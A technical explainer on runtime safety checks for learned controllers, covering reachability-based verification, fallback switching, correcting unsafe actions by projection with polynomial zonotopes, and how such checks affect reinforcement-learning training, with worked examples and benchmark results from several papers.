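The induction argument allows control to return to the learned controller immediately. Mehmood and colleagues tested this with 12 robots. The program rejected ten proposals, but all the robots reached their targets and never came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7.

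Returning control to the advanced controller immediately can cause chattering, in which the system switches rapidly between the two controllers. Maderbacher and colleagues saw this in a simulation of two connected water tanks. The advanced controller kept pumping water in, and the fallback kept closing the valve when the tanks were nearly full. The tanks never overflowed, but a real valve would wear out quickly.

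If the model allows a new action in every control period, the safety proof covers every pattern of switching, including chattering. But a real motor may not follow such rapid changes, and the plant can become unstable even if each controller would keep it stable by itself.

One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback stays in control. For the simulated Husky, Jäger and colleagues set it to 12.45 s, the longest time the fallback had needed to settle on the path in their simulations. At 0.5 m/s, the robot travels more than 6 m in that time, so even a brief error by the neural network gave the fallback control for almost a tenth of the 70 m track.

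For the robot with two fallbacks, Jäger and colleagues replaced the fixed time with a condition on the robot's state. The fallback takes over near the edge of the recoverable region and returns control once the robot is inside a much smaller ellipse around zero sideways offset and zero heading error. Shrinking this threshold by up to 20% made no consistent difference in a simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise. The learned controller could still drive straight back out of the ellipse, but the time the robot needs to travel between the two boundaries limits how often control can switch.

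### When the plant cannot stop safely

For fixed-wing aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest circling until a person can intervene. In their proof, they treat circling as safe forever, but a real aircraft eventually runs out of fuel and must also avoid other traffic while it circles.

A car can stop, but another vehicle may then hit it from behind. If the model lets other drivers do anything physically possible, their reachable sets soon cover the whole road, and no plan is permanently safe. Engineers can then prove a property weaker than permanent safety.

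One option, which robotics researchers call passive safety, is to guarantee that the vehicle is at rest if a collision happens. The program compares the vehicle's flowpipe with the places others could reach at the same time, but only until the vehicle has stopped. In the example, the car stops within about 2.2 s, so the program can ignore where a cyclist might be after that. The induction argument still works if the unsafe set contains only collisions in which the car is moving.

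Another option is to guarantee that the vehicle is not at fault. The program then assumes that other road users obey certain rules, such as keeping enough distance to brake. If a driver breaks these rules, a collision may follow, but not because the controlled vehicle broke a rule. This guarantee depends on which rules the engineers choose and whether people follow them.

A car that brakes to a stop in the fast lane of a motorway could satisfy both guarantees and still endanger its passengers. Steering to the hard shoulder first would usually be safer, but this manoeuvre takes longer and needs free space beside the lane, so the program can verify it in fewer situations.

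## Correcting a rejected action instead of discarding it

When the controller proposed accelerating towards the wall at 2 m/s², the program rejected the action and the car braked at 5 m/s² instead. A much smaller change would have been enough. If the car accelerates at a for one control period and then brakes, it stops in the worst case by

11.78 + 0.216a + 0.001a² metres

The wall is 12 m away, so every acceleration up to about 1.0 m/s² is safe. With a formula like this, the program can solve for the safe action closest to the proposed one instead of testing actions one by one. This method is called action projection.

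Nobody can write the formula by hand for a car that steers around obstacles. Kochdumper and colleagues obtain it from a single reachability computation that covers all actions.

### One flowpipe for every action

The program adds the action to the state variables and sets its rate of change to zero, as Shen and Chou do with Taylor models. The starting set then combines the measured state with the whole range of allowed actions, which the program stores as a zonotope:

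u = c + Gα, with every factor αₖ between −1 and 1

Each choice of factors stands for one action. For a car whose speed command ranges from 0 to 0.5 m/s, a factor of −1 means standing still and a factor of 1 means full speed.

The flowpipe is useful for correction only if it preserves these factors, so that the program can still tell which action leads to which states. A plain zonotope preserves them only where their effect is linear. A polynomial zonotope can also store products of factors, such as the combined effect of speed and steering:

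{ c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼqⱼ, with every αₖ and βⱼ between −1 and 1 }

The exponents E are whole numbers, so a generator gᵢ can be multiplied by a product such as α₁α₂ or α₁²α₂. If every generator is multiplied by a single factor to the first power, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

Here the dependent factors α represent the action. The independent factors β represent everything the program cannot choose, including the disturbance, the sensor error and the approximation error. To keep the products, Kochdumper and colleagues replace the differential equation in each step with a polynomial and an error bound, instead of the tangent that conservative linearisation uses.

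Much of the computation can be done before deployment. In the experiments, CORA computed between 1 and 256 flowpipes per plant in advance, each for a whole region of starting states. At run time the program inserts the measured state into the stored polynomial, so most of the remaining computation goes into correcting the action.

### From an obstacle to an inequality

As with a plain zonotope, the program looks for a face h·x ≤ d of the obstacle that has the whole enclosure beyond it. For a polynomial zonotope, the test becomes:

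h·c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) h·gᵢ − Σⱼ |h·qⱼ| > d

The program sets every β to its worst value but leaves the α as unknowns. This gives a polynomial inequality on the action, and any action that satisfies it keeps the plant beyond that face, regardless of the disturbance.

Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate this with a small plant that has two state variables and two inputs:

x₁' = 4 + 2x₂u₁ + w, x₂' = 1.7 + u₁u₂

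It starts at (0, 0) and runs for one second. The input u₁ can be between −1 and 0, u₂ between 0 and 2, and the disturbance w between −0.01 and 0.01. In terms of the factors, u₁ = −0.5 + 0.5α₁ and u₂ = 1 + α₂. The program encloses the final states as

x₁ = 3.4 + 0.34α₁ + 0.25α₂ − 0.49α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ + 0.1β

x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₁α₂

This plant is simple enough to solve by hand, and the exact solution differs only in having coefficients of 0.35 and −0.5 instead of 0.34 and −0.49. The disturbance can shift x₁ by at most 0.01, so most of the 0.1 in front of β allows for approximation errors.

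The obstacle is the region where 4x₁ + x₂ is at least 14 and x₁ + 4x₂ is at least 8. To miss it, the plant has to stay below one of these limits. Take the second. The constant part of x₁ + 4x₂ is 3.4 + 4 × 1.2 = 8.2, and β can add 0.1, so the terms with α must come to −0.3 or less:

2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ + 1.51α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ ≤ −0.3

The other face gives

1.86α₁ + 0.5α₂ − 1.46α₁α₂ + α₁² + α₁²α₂ ≤ −1.2

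Suppose the controller proposes the factors (0.3, 0), which means u₁ = −0.35 and u₂ = 1. The left sides of the inequalities are then 0.72 and 0.65, so the action fails both and leads into the obstacle. The program finds the nearest factors that satisfy at least one inequality, which Kochdumper and colleagues give as (0.04, 0.2), or u₁ = −0.48 and u₂ = 1.2.

With the paper's rounded coefficients, that point gives −0.24, which just misses the limit of −0.3. The nearest point that satisfies the printed inequality is about (0.01, 0.19). This discrepancy hardly matters in an illustration, but on a vehicle the program should check every corrected action against the inequalities before applying it, because numerical solvers also satisfy their constraints only to within a tolerance.

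### Finding the nearest safe action

In the example, satisfying the first face's inequality would take a change of about 0.86, compared with 0.34 for the second. With only two faces, the program could solve both problems and keep the smaller change. But a real flowpipe may touch a four-sided obstacle in ten successive time intervals, and the program can choose a different face in each, which gives 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million.

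Kochdumper and colleagues make the choice with a mixed-integer solver, which handles ordinary variables together with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Each face in each interval gets a 0–1 variable that turns its inequality on or off, and exactly one face of each obstacle must be on in every interval. Under these constraints, the solver minimises the distance between the corrected factors and the proposed ones. It can rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

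The terminal safe set requires no such choice because the last enclosure must lie on the inner side of every one of its faces. Each face adds one more inequality.

"Nearest" is measured here in the factors rather than in physical units. On a small car with speeds from 0 to 0.5 m/s and steering angles of ±0.3 radians, a change of 0.25 m/s counts as much as a change of 0.3 radians. An engineer who would rather slow the car than turn it could weight the two factors differently.

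A polynomial problem with 0–1 variables can take too long to solve, so Kochdumper and colleagues also describe simpler versions. The linear version encloses each polynomial zonotope in a plain one, so every product of factors becomes independent uncertainty. It also minimises the sum of the absolute changes instead of the usual distance. A quadratic version keeps products of two factors and encloses only the higher terms. Applied to the example, they give quite different corrections:

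| Terms that keep their link to the action | Corrected factors | Distance from (0.3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| all | (0.01, 0.19) | 0.34 |
| up to two factors | (−0.05, 0.24) | 0.42 |
| linear only | (−0.99, 0) | 1.29 |

All three corrections are safe. But the linear version has to allow for an extra 2.01 on the left side of the inequality, which pushes α₁ almost to the end of its range. With a slightly larger obstacle, it would have to change α₂ too. The loss is this large because the example has strong products and covers a wide range of actions. A linear plant has no products, so the linear version loses nothing. The program can also test the proposed action against the full polynomials first, so it doesn't reject an action merely because of the simplification.

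Merging similar inequalities from neighbouring time intervals also saves time. For example, 1.1α₁ + 0.7α₁α₂ ≤ 0.3 and 1.3α₁ + 0.5α₁α₂ ≤ 0.3 can be replaced by 1.2α₁ + 0.6α₁α₂ ≤ 0.1, which implies both. The solver then has fewer faces to choose between, but the merged inequality excludes a few safe actions.

The vehicle's size adds further factors. The flowpipe follows the car's centre, so the program adds a rectangle that turns with the car's heading, and the inequalities must hold for every point of that rectangle. Treating the rectangle's length and width as independent uncertainty would be safe but very conservative, so Kochdumper and colleagues eliminate the extra factors algebraically.

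The paper's example of this elimination has the wrong inequality sign. The inequality α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₁²α₃ ≤ 1.5 must hold for every α₃ between −1 and 1. The worst case is α₃ = 1, which gives α₁² + α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5, but the paper prints "≥". A program that followed the example would accept α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, although the left side of the original inequality can then reach 3.

### Results in traffic and on a small car

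Kochdumper and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with a model of a BMW 320i. A separate tool predicted everywhere the other vehicles could go if they obeyed the traffic rules. The controller had learned to drive without the check.

| | Collisions | Goal reached | Mean optimisation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 10 | 1,907 | – |
| With correction | 0 | 1,925 | 0.043 s |
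| With correction and merged inequalities | 0 | 1,924 | 0.035 s |

The check prevented all ten collisions, and the car reached its goal slightly more often than without it. Even if all ten runs that had collided now succeeded, at least eight runs that had failed for other reasons must have succeeded too. Braking on every rejection might well have lowered the number of successful runs, but the experiment didn't test this.

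The controller was already safe in 99.5% of scenarios, so the evidence on collisions comes from ten cases. The program made a new plan every 0.4 s, and the flowpipe covered only 0.8 s, which is less time than a car at 10 m/s needs to brake to a stop. Kochdumper and colleagues acknowledge that the basic method guarantees safety only up to the horizon. To extend the guarantee, they suggest adding a failsafe planner or requiring every plan to end in a safe stop.

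They also tried the method on a real F1tenth car, a one-tenth-scale racer like the one Musau and colleagues used. The plan covered two seconds and had two segments with constant inputs, because a single constant input would often leave no safe choice. The car enclosed the points from its laser scanner in polytopes, and its onboard computer solved the quadratic version of the problem in 0.14 s on average. The car crashed into an obstacle without the check, but drove around the obstacle and reached the goal when the check was on.

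This was a demonstration on one course at no more than 0.5 m/s. The average optimisation took 0.14 s, during which a car moves 7 cm at that speed but would move 1.4 m at 10 m/s. That time is also longer than the 50 ms control period of Musau's car. The optimisation took only 0.004 s for a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, because the drone's safe actions formed a single convex region and the solver needed no 0–1 variables.

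### Trying random plans

A program can also search for a safe action without an optimiser. The method in *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020) draws random plans, sorts them by their distance from the learned controller's proposal and takes a close one that passes the check. Each plan is a simple manoeuvre with a few parameters. For a drone, these are the three components of its peak velocity. The drone reaches this velocity at 1.5 s, then slows to a stop at 3 s. A conventional controller steers the drone along this path, and the program enlarges the flowpipe to cover the tracking error.

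The guarantee depends on the tracking error bound, which comes from simulations at the corners of the range of possible states and inputs. If the largest error occurs elsewhere, the flowpipe may be too small.

Random search for a safe plan works with three parameters but quickly becomes impractical with more. If a tenth of each parameter's range is safe, independently of the others, then one random plan in a thousand is safe with three parameters, and one in ten billion with ten.

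Kochdumper and colleagues compared the two methods on the three-parameter drone, using the same trained controller and 100 simulated tunnels. Both checks changed the controller's command in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps (88%). Projection changed the velocity command by 1.13 m/s on average, only 7% less than the 1.22 m/s for random sampling. However, this task has few enough parameters for sampling to do well. Kochdumper and colleagues expect smaller corrections to help the drone complete its task, but they don't report how often it did.

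### Moving the enclosure out of the obstacle

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) correct the action in small steps. They measure how badly an enclosure and an obstacle overlap using the factor v by which both shapes would have to grow or shrink around their centres to just touch. The shapes overlap or touch if v is 1 or less, and there is a gap between them if v is greater than 1.

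Suppose an enclosure extends 0.3 m to each side of its centre, a post extends 0.2 m, and the centres are 0.4 m apart. Then v = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which is below 1, so they overlap. If an extra 1 m/s of sideways velocity moves the enclosure 0.1 m further from the post, it raises v by 0.2. The drone therefore needs slightly more than 1 m/s of extra sideways velocity to bring v above 1.

In general, a linear program computes v, and the derivative of v gives the direction in which to change each command. The algorithm takes a small step in that direction, brings the command back into the permitted range if necessary, recomputes the flowpipe and tests again. Finally, it checks the whole plan for collisions and confirms that the robot comes to a stop.

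Following the slope makes longer plans practical. A plan for the simulated Turtlebot has eight steps with two commands each, or 16 numbers, which is too many for random search. But every correction requires a new flowpipe, whereas projection uses one flowpipe for all actions. Following the slope also doesn't guarantee finding the nearest safe plan, or any safe plan. For example, when the robot is between two posts, a correction that moves it away from one may move it into the other.

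Selim and colleagues compared their method with RTS in simulation:

| Robot | Measure | Random sampling | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot | goal reached | 52% | 57% |
| Quadrotor | goal reached | 66% | 76% |
| Point mass | mean computing time | 60 ms | 30 ms |
| Hexarotor in wind | mean computing time | 291 ms | 72 ms |
| Hexarotor in wind | collisions | 2% | 0% |

Sampling accounts for only part of the difference in speed. Selim and colleagues explain that RTS converts zonotopes into lists of faces, which takes exponentially longer as the number of generators grows, while their linear program works with the generators directly. Their robots also choose from more flexible plans. Even so, a computation time of 72 ms, with a standard deviation of 35 ms, leaves little spare time in a 100 ms time step.

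This method computes flowpipes from recorded data instead of a known differential equation. The flowpipes cover only the sampled instants, so the method could miss a collision between them. Neither paper compares gradient steps with projection.

### When no correction is available in time

The search can fail because every action is unsafe or because the flowpipe is too large. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that their method can make the flowpipe too large because the program bounds the approximation error over the whole range of actions, so the bound is larger than it would be for any one of them. An action that the combined flowpipe rules out may therefore pass when the program checks it alone. Checking the proposed action by itself first, and using the combined flowpipe only if that check fails, takes the least computation. Splitting the range of actions into smaller pieces also reduces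 the error, but each piece needs its own flowpipe.

The optimiser may also run out of time. A mixed-integer solver often finds a permitted solution well before it can prove that no closer one exists. Any permitted solution is safe, so at the deadline the program can use the closest one it has found.

If correction yields no safe action, the program continues with the stored fallback, just as it would without correction. All three methods rely on such a fallback. RTS continues its previous plan, which ends in braking, and the method of Selim and colleagues does the same when its time limit expires. Kochdumper and colleagues keep the previous safe solution or start a failsafe manoeuvre if the calculation is late. Correction reduces how often the fallback takes over, but the program still has to verify and store one in every control period.

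Choosing the nearest safe action can also leave few safe actions for the next step. In front of the wall, the program corrects an acceleration of 2 m/s² to 1 m/s², which leaves 4 mm to spare in the worst case. If the car then moves as the model predicts without disturbance, the gentlest action that passes the next check is braking at about 4.7 m/s². The car stays safe, but the passengers feel it speed up and then brake almost as hard as it can. Subtracting a margin from the permitted distance would make the correction earlier and gentler.

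### Convex sets of safe actions

These three methods date from 2020 to 2022. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues describe projection to the closest safe action as widely used. They assume that the safe actions form a convex set, and they consider this assumption mild because engineers commonly construct such sets inside the true safe region.

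A convex set of safe actions removes the 0–1 variables and makes the nearest action unique. If a post stands directly in front of a car, the safe steering angles form two separate ranges, one to the left and one to the right. A proposal to drive straight ahead is equally far from both, so a tiny change in the network's output can switch the correction from one side to the other. A convex set can contain only one of the ranges, which prevents the switching as long as the program keeps to the same side. But if that side is later blocked, the program will find no safe action, even though the other side may be free.

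*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) combines such a correction with a guarantee beyond the horizon. The zonotope of possible next states must lie inside another zonotope, from which some controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. Checking this containment exactly is hard, so the method uses a stricter condition that is linear and requires no 0–1 variables in the solver. Like any region computed in advance, the outer zonotope has to suit the obstacles actually present.

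Another correction, adapted from an existing method called the ray mask, moves an action along a straight line towards a point inside the safe set. The result may not be the nearest safe action, but this method can keep different proposed actions distinct. Projection, which picks the nearest safe action, often maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, which can slow learning if the check runs during training.

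Some recent systems still replace a rejected action outright. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, a real drone switches to a conventional feedback controller when an action is rejected. The paper reduces the number of rejections, instead of correcting rejected actions, by estimating the disturbance bounds during the flight. This raised the average share of accepted actions in the narrow part of the course from 25% to 63%.

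## Running the check while the controller is learning

At the start of training, a network outputs nearly random actions. Without the check, a car learning by trial and error would hit the wall many times before it learned to brake. Because the safety proof does not depend on the controller, an engineer can run the check from the first training step.

The check can be worth running even if all the training happens in simulation, where crashes do no damage. Walter and colleagues explain that a network trained without it may learn to do the task in a way that relies on unsafe states. If the check then blocks those states at deployment, the network may perform poorly or fail because it never learned a safe alternative.

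However, the check also changes the experience from which the network learns.

### What the learning algorithm records

In reinforcement learning, the network receives a state and proposes an action. It then receives the next state and a reward, a number the engineer defines. The learning algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state as one record, and uses many such records to adjust the network's weights to increase the total reward over time.

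When the program alters an action, the algorithm could store either the proposed action or the applied one. In the earlier example, the network proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² and the program applies 1 m/s², the nearest safe value. Suppose the reward is the speed after one control period, here 10.1, and the engineer may subtract a penalty of 1 for each intervention. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this:

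| Name | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2 | 10.1 |
| Adaption penalty | 2 | 9.1 |
| Safe action | 1 | 10.1 |
| Both (two records) | 2 and 1 | 9.1 and 10.1 |

The safe-action record describes the physics correctly, since the car did accelerate at 1 m/s². But on-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), assume that the current network chose every recorded action. Off-policy algorithms, such as TD3 and SAC, can also learn from actions chosen in other ways, so this record suits them better.

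### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods by how they handle unsafe actions. Replacement discards an unsafe action and applies a verified one instead, either the fallback's or a random safe one. Projection applies the safe action nearest to the unsafe one. With masking, the program computes the safe actions first, and the network can choose only from those.

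Masking is simplest when the network chooses from a short list of actions. Suppose it gives accelerating a probability of 50%, coasting 30% and braking 20%, and accelerating is unsafe. The program sets the first probability to zero and divides the others by the remaining 50%. The resulting truncated distribution gives coasting 60% and braking 40%. For a continuous action, the program would cut off the unsafe part of the probability curve and scale up the rest. This is easy for a single interval, but with several action variables and an irregular safe set, the remaining probability is hard to calculate.

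Krasowski and colleagues avoid that calculation by shrinking the range of allowed actions onto the safe range. Their formula requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. If the car can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², and only accelerations above 1 m/s² are unsafe, the largest safe range centred on zero runs from −1 to 1, so the network can no longer brake hard. One period later, it may be that only hard braking passes the check, in which case no safe range centred on zero exists. The ray mask extends this rescaling to sets of other shapes.

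The methods also differ in which actions the car takes during learning. Suppose the network's proposals are spread evenly between 0 and 2 m/s², so that half of them exceed the safe limit of 1 m/s². Projection replaces each unsafe proposal with exactly 1 m/s², and replacement by the fallback replaces it with full braking. Random replacement picks from the whole safe range of −5 to 1 m/s², which gives the learning algorithm more varied outcomes but makes the car drive more erratically.

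### A benchmark on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor in position. The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane, has six state variables and is subject to random disturbances. For each task, all methods used the same precomputed safe set.

The team trained controllers with TD3, SAC, DQN (an algorithm for discrete actions), and both a continuous and a discrete version of PPO. They repeated each training run with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

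All the checked controllers stayed safe during and after training. The theory predicts this, because the simulated disturbances never exceeded the assumed bounds. The result therefore mainly confirms that the check was implemented correctly.

The table shows how four of the algorithms performed on the quadrotor after training, with the check still on. A reward of zero would be perfect. The percentages show the share of actions that the program altered.

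| Algorithm | No check | Random replacement | Replacement, penalty | Projection | Projection, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) |

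Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement earned the highest reward in training. Penalising interventions raised the reward and reduced the number of interventions for both replacement and projection. With continuous PPO, however, projection did better than unpenalised replacement, and with TD3 the penalty did not help replacement. Masking was the best method with TD3 (−0.16) but did worse than every other checked variant in the table with continuous PPO (−0.43).

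Without the check, three of these four algorithms produced controllers with violation rates of 94% to 96%. The fourth, discrete PPO, flew without any violations in the final test, and its reward matched that of the best checked version.

Storing the applied action worked badly with PPO, as the theory suggests. The program altered between 68% and 86% of the trained controllers' actions. This kind of record omits the rejected proposal, so training doesn't directly make that proposal less likely. Storing the applied action worked much better with TD3, where the program altered only 7% of actions with random replacement.

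The checked controllers learned about as fast as the unchecked ones or faster, partly because they had fewer actions to explore. Kochdumper and colleagues reported a larger gain, with 400,000 training steps for the checked controller and 2 million for the unchecked one.

Two small tasks are weak evidence for a general ranking. In both, the controller has to return to a resting point in the middle of the safe set, so the safe action is usually also a good one. But when a car has to pass close to an obstacle, its best action may be right at the limit of what is safe. Projection would apply that action, while random replacement could apply almost any action.

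Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real systems, because engineers often describe a complicated machine by a simple model with an added disturbance. This is a reasonable argument for the safety result but a weaker one for the comparison of which method learns best, and they ask for more complex benchmarks before anyone draws firmer conclusions. Their survey also reports that replacement by a fallback did better than random replacement in an energy management task, and that masking converged slightly faster than projection in a cruise control task.

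### Projection in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues study why projection can slow learning. In the car example, proposals of 1.5, 2 and 5 m/s² all become 1 m/s², so all three lead to the same next state and reward. They call this action aliasing. With several action variables, it affects all proposals that lie on the same line perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

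Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward of each action. The controller then changes its proposals in the direction that raises the estimate. If the engineer treats projection as part of the environment, the critic learns to give every proposal above 1 m/s² the same estimate, so a controller that proposes 5 m/s² gets no indication that it should propose less.

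An engineer can instead treat projection as the last layer of the controller. The critic then rates only applied actions, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposal would change the applied action. When the proposal is above 1 m/s², a small change to it doesn't change the applied action, so the calculated slope is zero. With two action variables, the controller can still learn to move along the boundary, unless the applied action is at a corner of the safe set.

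In theory, the best achievable reward is the same for both designs. For algorithms whose critic rates states instead of actions, such as A2C, each update is also identical, and the experiments confirmed this. With TD3, the two designs differ because a critic is never perfect. Its estimate usually keeps some slope where it should be flat, while the slope in the policy version is exactly zero.

A penalty that grows with the size of the correction can restore the missing slope. Markgraf and colleagues use

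w ‖u − u_safe‖²

where u is the proposed action, u_safe is the applied one and w is a weight. With w = 0.5, proposing 2 m/s² costs 0.5 and proposing 3 m/s² costs 2, so the controller learns to prefer the smaller excess.

In the policy version, the engineer can add this term directly to the training objective, but it only moves proposals as far as the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties. This critic can also move proposals into the interior of the set, because an action there may avoid later corrections.

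They tested all versions with TD3 on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs each. The table gives the mean total reward per test episode, where higher (closer to zero) is better. For each version with a penalty, it shows the best result from four values of w.

| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, added term | Policy, second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
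| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation among obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Heating and battery control | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without modifications, the environment version was clearly better on the three harder tasks, where some runs of the policy version did not converge. With one of the two modifications, the policy version matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task, according to the team's statistical tests. Choosing the best of four weights somewhat inflates the scores of the modified versions, and results varied widely between runs.

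The policy version also took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long to train, because the program has to differentiate through the projection, a calculation the deployed controller doesn't need.

These results also qualify the advice to penalise interventions. On the heating task, a penalty weight of 1 eliminated all interventions in the environment version, but the mean reward fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the navigation task with A2C, the same weight increased the number of interventions per episode from 57 to 100 and lowered the reward from −19.5 to −50.2.

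### Exact gradients through the safety layer

TD3 and PPO estimate from samples how an action affects the reward. A differentiable simulator can calculate it, because every step from the action to the reward is a formula with a known slope. Walter and colleagues extend this kind of training to controllers with a safety layer. By the chain rule, the effect of a proposal is the product of two slopes:

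(change in reward per change in applied action) × (change in applied action per change in proposal)

The first slope includes the effect on the next state. The second slope is zero when a proposal of 2 m/s² is projected, so the controller gets no learning signal from that proposal, even with an exact simulator.

Rescaling, the idea behind the ray mask, keeps the second slope above zero. Suppose the program takes braking at 2 m/s² as the point inside the safe set and maps the range from −2 to 5 onto −2 to 1. Each change in the proposal then changes the applied action by 3/7 as much, so the controller can still learn from every proposal. But rescaling also alters safe proposals. For example, a proposal to coast becomes braking at about 1.1 m/s².

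Walter and colleagues adapted both projection and the ray mask, in part by changing how the program calculates gradients. On three simulated control tasks, their checked controllers did at least as well as unchecked controllers and those trained with sampling-based algorithms, in final reward and in the number of simulated steps needed to learn. The method requires a differentiable simulator, and the gradients can be misleading when the motion involves sudden contacts, such as a robot's foot hitting the ground.

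### Whether the controller comes to rely on the check

A network trained under the check can easily come to depend on it. If the network always proposes 5 m/s² and the program always corrects this to a safe value, the car drives well and the rewards are good. Without the check, the network would drive the car into the wall. The car never carried out the 5 m/s² acceleration, so the learning algorithm has no record of what it does in that situation.

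Intervention rates after training give some idea of how common this is. In the Krasowski benchmark, the program still altered about half of the actions of the SAC controllers trained with projection. On Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor task, TD3 controllers in the environment version needed 194 interventions per test episode. That was probably almost every step, since the highest averages in that experiment were just under 200. A penalty with a weight of 2 reduced the number to 46 and improved the reward.

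Neither team tested what happens when the check is removed after training. If the check never alters an action during an episode, the controller would have behaved identically without it. With a weight of 1, the penalised controllers on the heating task had no actions altered in testing. But the tests covered only 70 episodes, and even if those were independent, they could not rule out an intervention in one episode out of 25. One missed intervention can be enough to cause a crash, so a low rate does not justify switching the check off.

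The intervention rate can also overstate the dependence, because it includes false alarms. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, the drone study described earlier, the program accepted many more actions once it estimated the disturbance bounds during flight. This suggests that many rejections under the original bounds were unnecessary. Fewer false alarms would also help during training, since the network could try more safe actions.

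Adding the check only after training does not always cause the failures that Walter and colleagues warn about. Kochdumper and colleagues trained a traffic controller without the check, and it did slightly better when the check was added. But the controller was already safe in nearly all scenarios, so the check rarely had to intervene.

A team can use simulation to measure how much the controller relies on the check. The check evaluates each proposed action as usual, but the simulated plant carries out the action even if the check rejects it. The number of crashes measures this reliance, and the number of rejected actions that did no harm gives a rough indication of how cautious the check is.

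## When the model, the sensors or the predictions are wrong

An accepted action is guaranteed to keep the plant safe only if the plant moves as its equation allows for some disturbance in W, its true state lies in the starting set, and everything else that moves stays inside its predicted region. The guarantee also requires that the hardware apply the action on time and that the program be free of harmful bugs and rounding errors.

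Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) state such conditions in a theorem in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. Their monitor checks a learned proof of safety over a region ahead of the plant. Its verdict is reliable only if that region contains the plant's true motion and each calculation finishes before the next observation. To guarantee the next 2.2 s with an observation every 50 ms, the monitor must check 2.3 s ahead, which is two observation intervals more than the guarantee covers.

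For the car in front of the wall, coasting passes the check with only 22 cm to spare. The table shows how far off each bound could be, with the others unchanged, before the car might reach the wall.

| Assumption | Bound in the check | Bound at which the car might reach the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | 0.1 m | 0.32 m |
| Speed error | 0.1 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Disturbance | 0.2 m/s² | 0.29 m/s² |

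### Errors in the measured state

Kochdumper and colleagues handle sensor errors by adding a set V of possible errors to the measured state x₀, so the flowpipe starts from x₀ ⊕ V instead of a single point. With zonotopes, this adds only a few generators. Selim and colleagues start from the measured point and leave measurement noise to future work.

V has to include errors that never average out. If a car's tyres are 2% larger than its wheel-speed sensor assumes, the sensor reads about 9.8 m/s whenever the car drives at 10 m/s. According to the table, this error alone could make the car hit the wall.

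The program can also compare each measurement with the enclosure it predicted one period earlier, and keep only the states that are consistent with both. If no state is, at least one of the bounds is wrong.

### Fitting the bounds to recorded runs

Engineers can derive W and V from recordings of the real plant. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines the goal, called reachset conformance. In every recorded run, and at every moment up to a final time, the measurement must lie inside the reachable set that the model gives for that run's starting state and commands. For a linear plant, the procedure is as follows:

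1. Engineers drive the plant with known commands and record the measurements.
2. For each run, a program simulates the model without disturbance and subtracts the result from the measurements. The remaining deviations combine disturbances, sensor errors and mistakes in the equation.
3. The program searches for the W and V that explain all the deviations with the smallest reachable sets, adding up their sizes over all times and runs.
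4. The check uses W in the equation and V in the starting set.

Suppose that the car brakes from an exactly known speed in every run. The largest deviations from the predicted speed are 0.04 m/s after 0.1 s, 0.12 m/s after 0.5 s and 0.22 m/s after 1 s. A sensor error of up to V has the same effect at any time, but a disturbance of up to W has more effect the longer it acts. Together they can explain a deviation of V + Wt, so they must satisfy

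V + 0.1W ≥ 0.04, V + 0.5W ≥ 0.12, V + W ≥ 0.22

The best solution is V = 0.02 m/s and W = 0.2 m/s², which gives half-widths of 0.04, 0.12 and 0.22, for a total of 0.38. Attributing all the error to the sensor, with V = 0.22 and W = 0, also fits the recordings, but the half-widths then total 0.66.

The difference matters most after the recordings end. After two seconds of braking, the best solution allows for a deviation of 0.42 m/s, while the sensor-only solution still allows for 0.22 m/s. Test runs should therefore last at least as long as the flowpipe.

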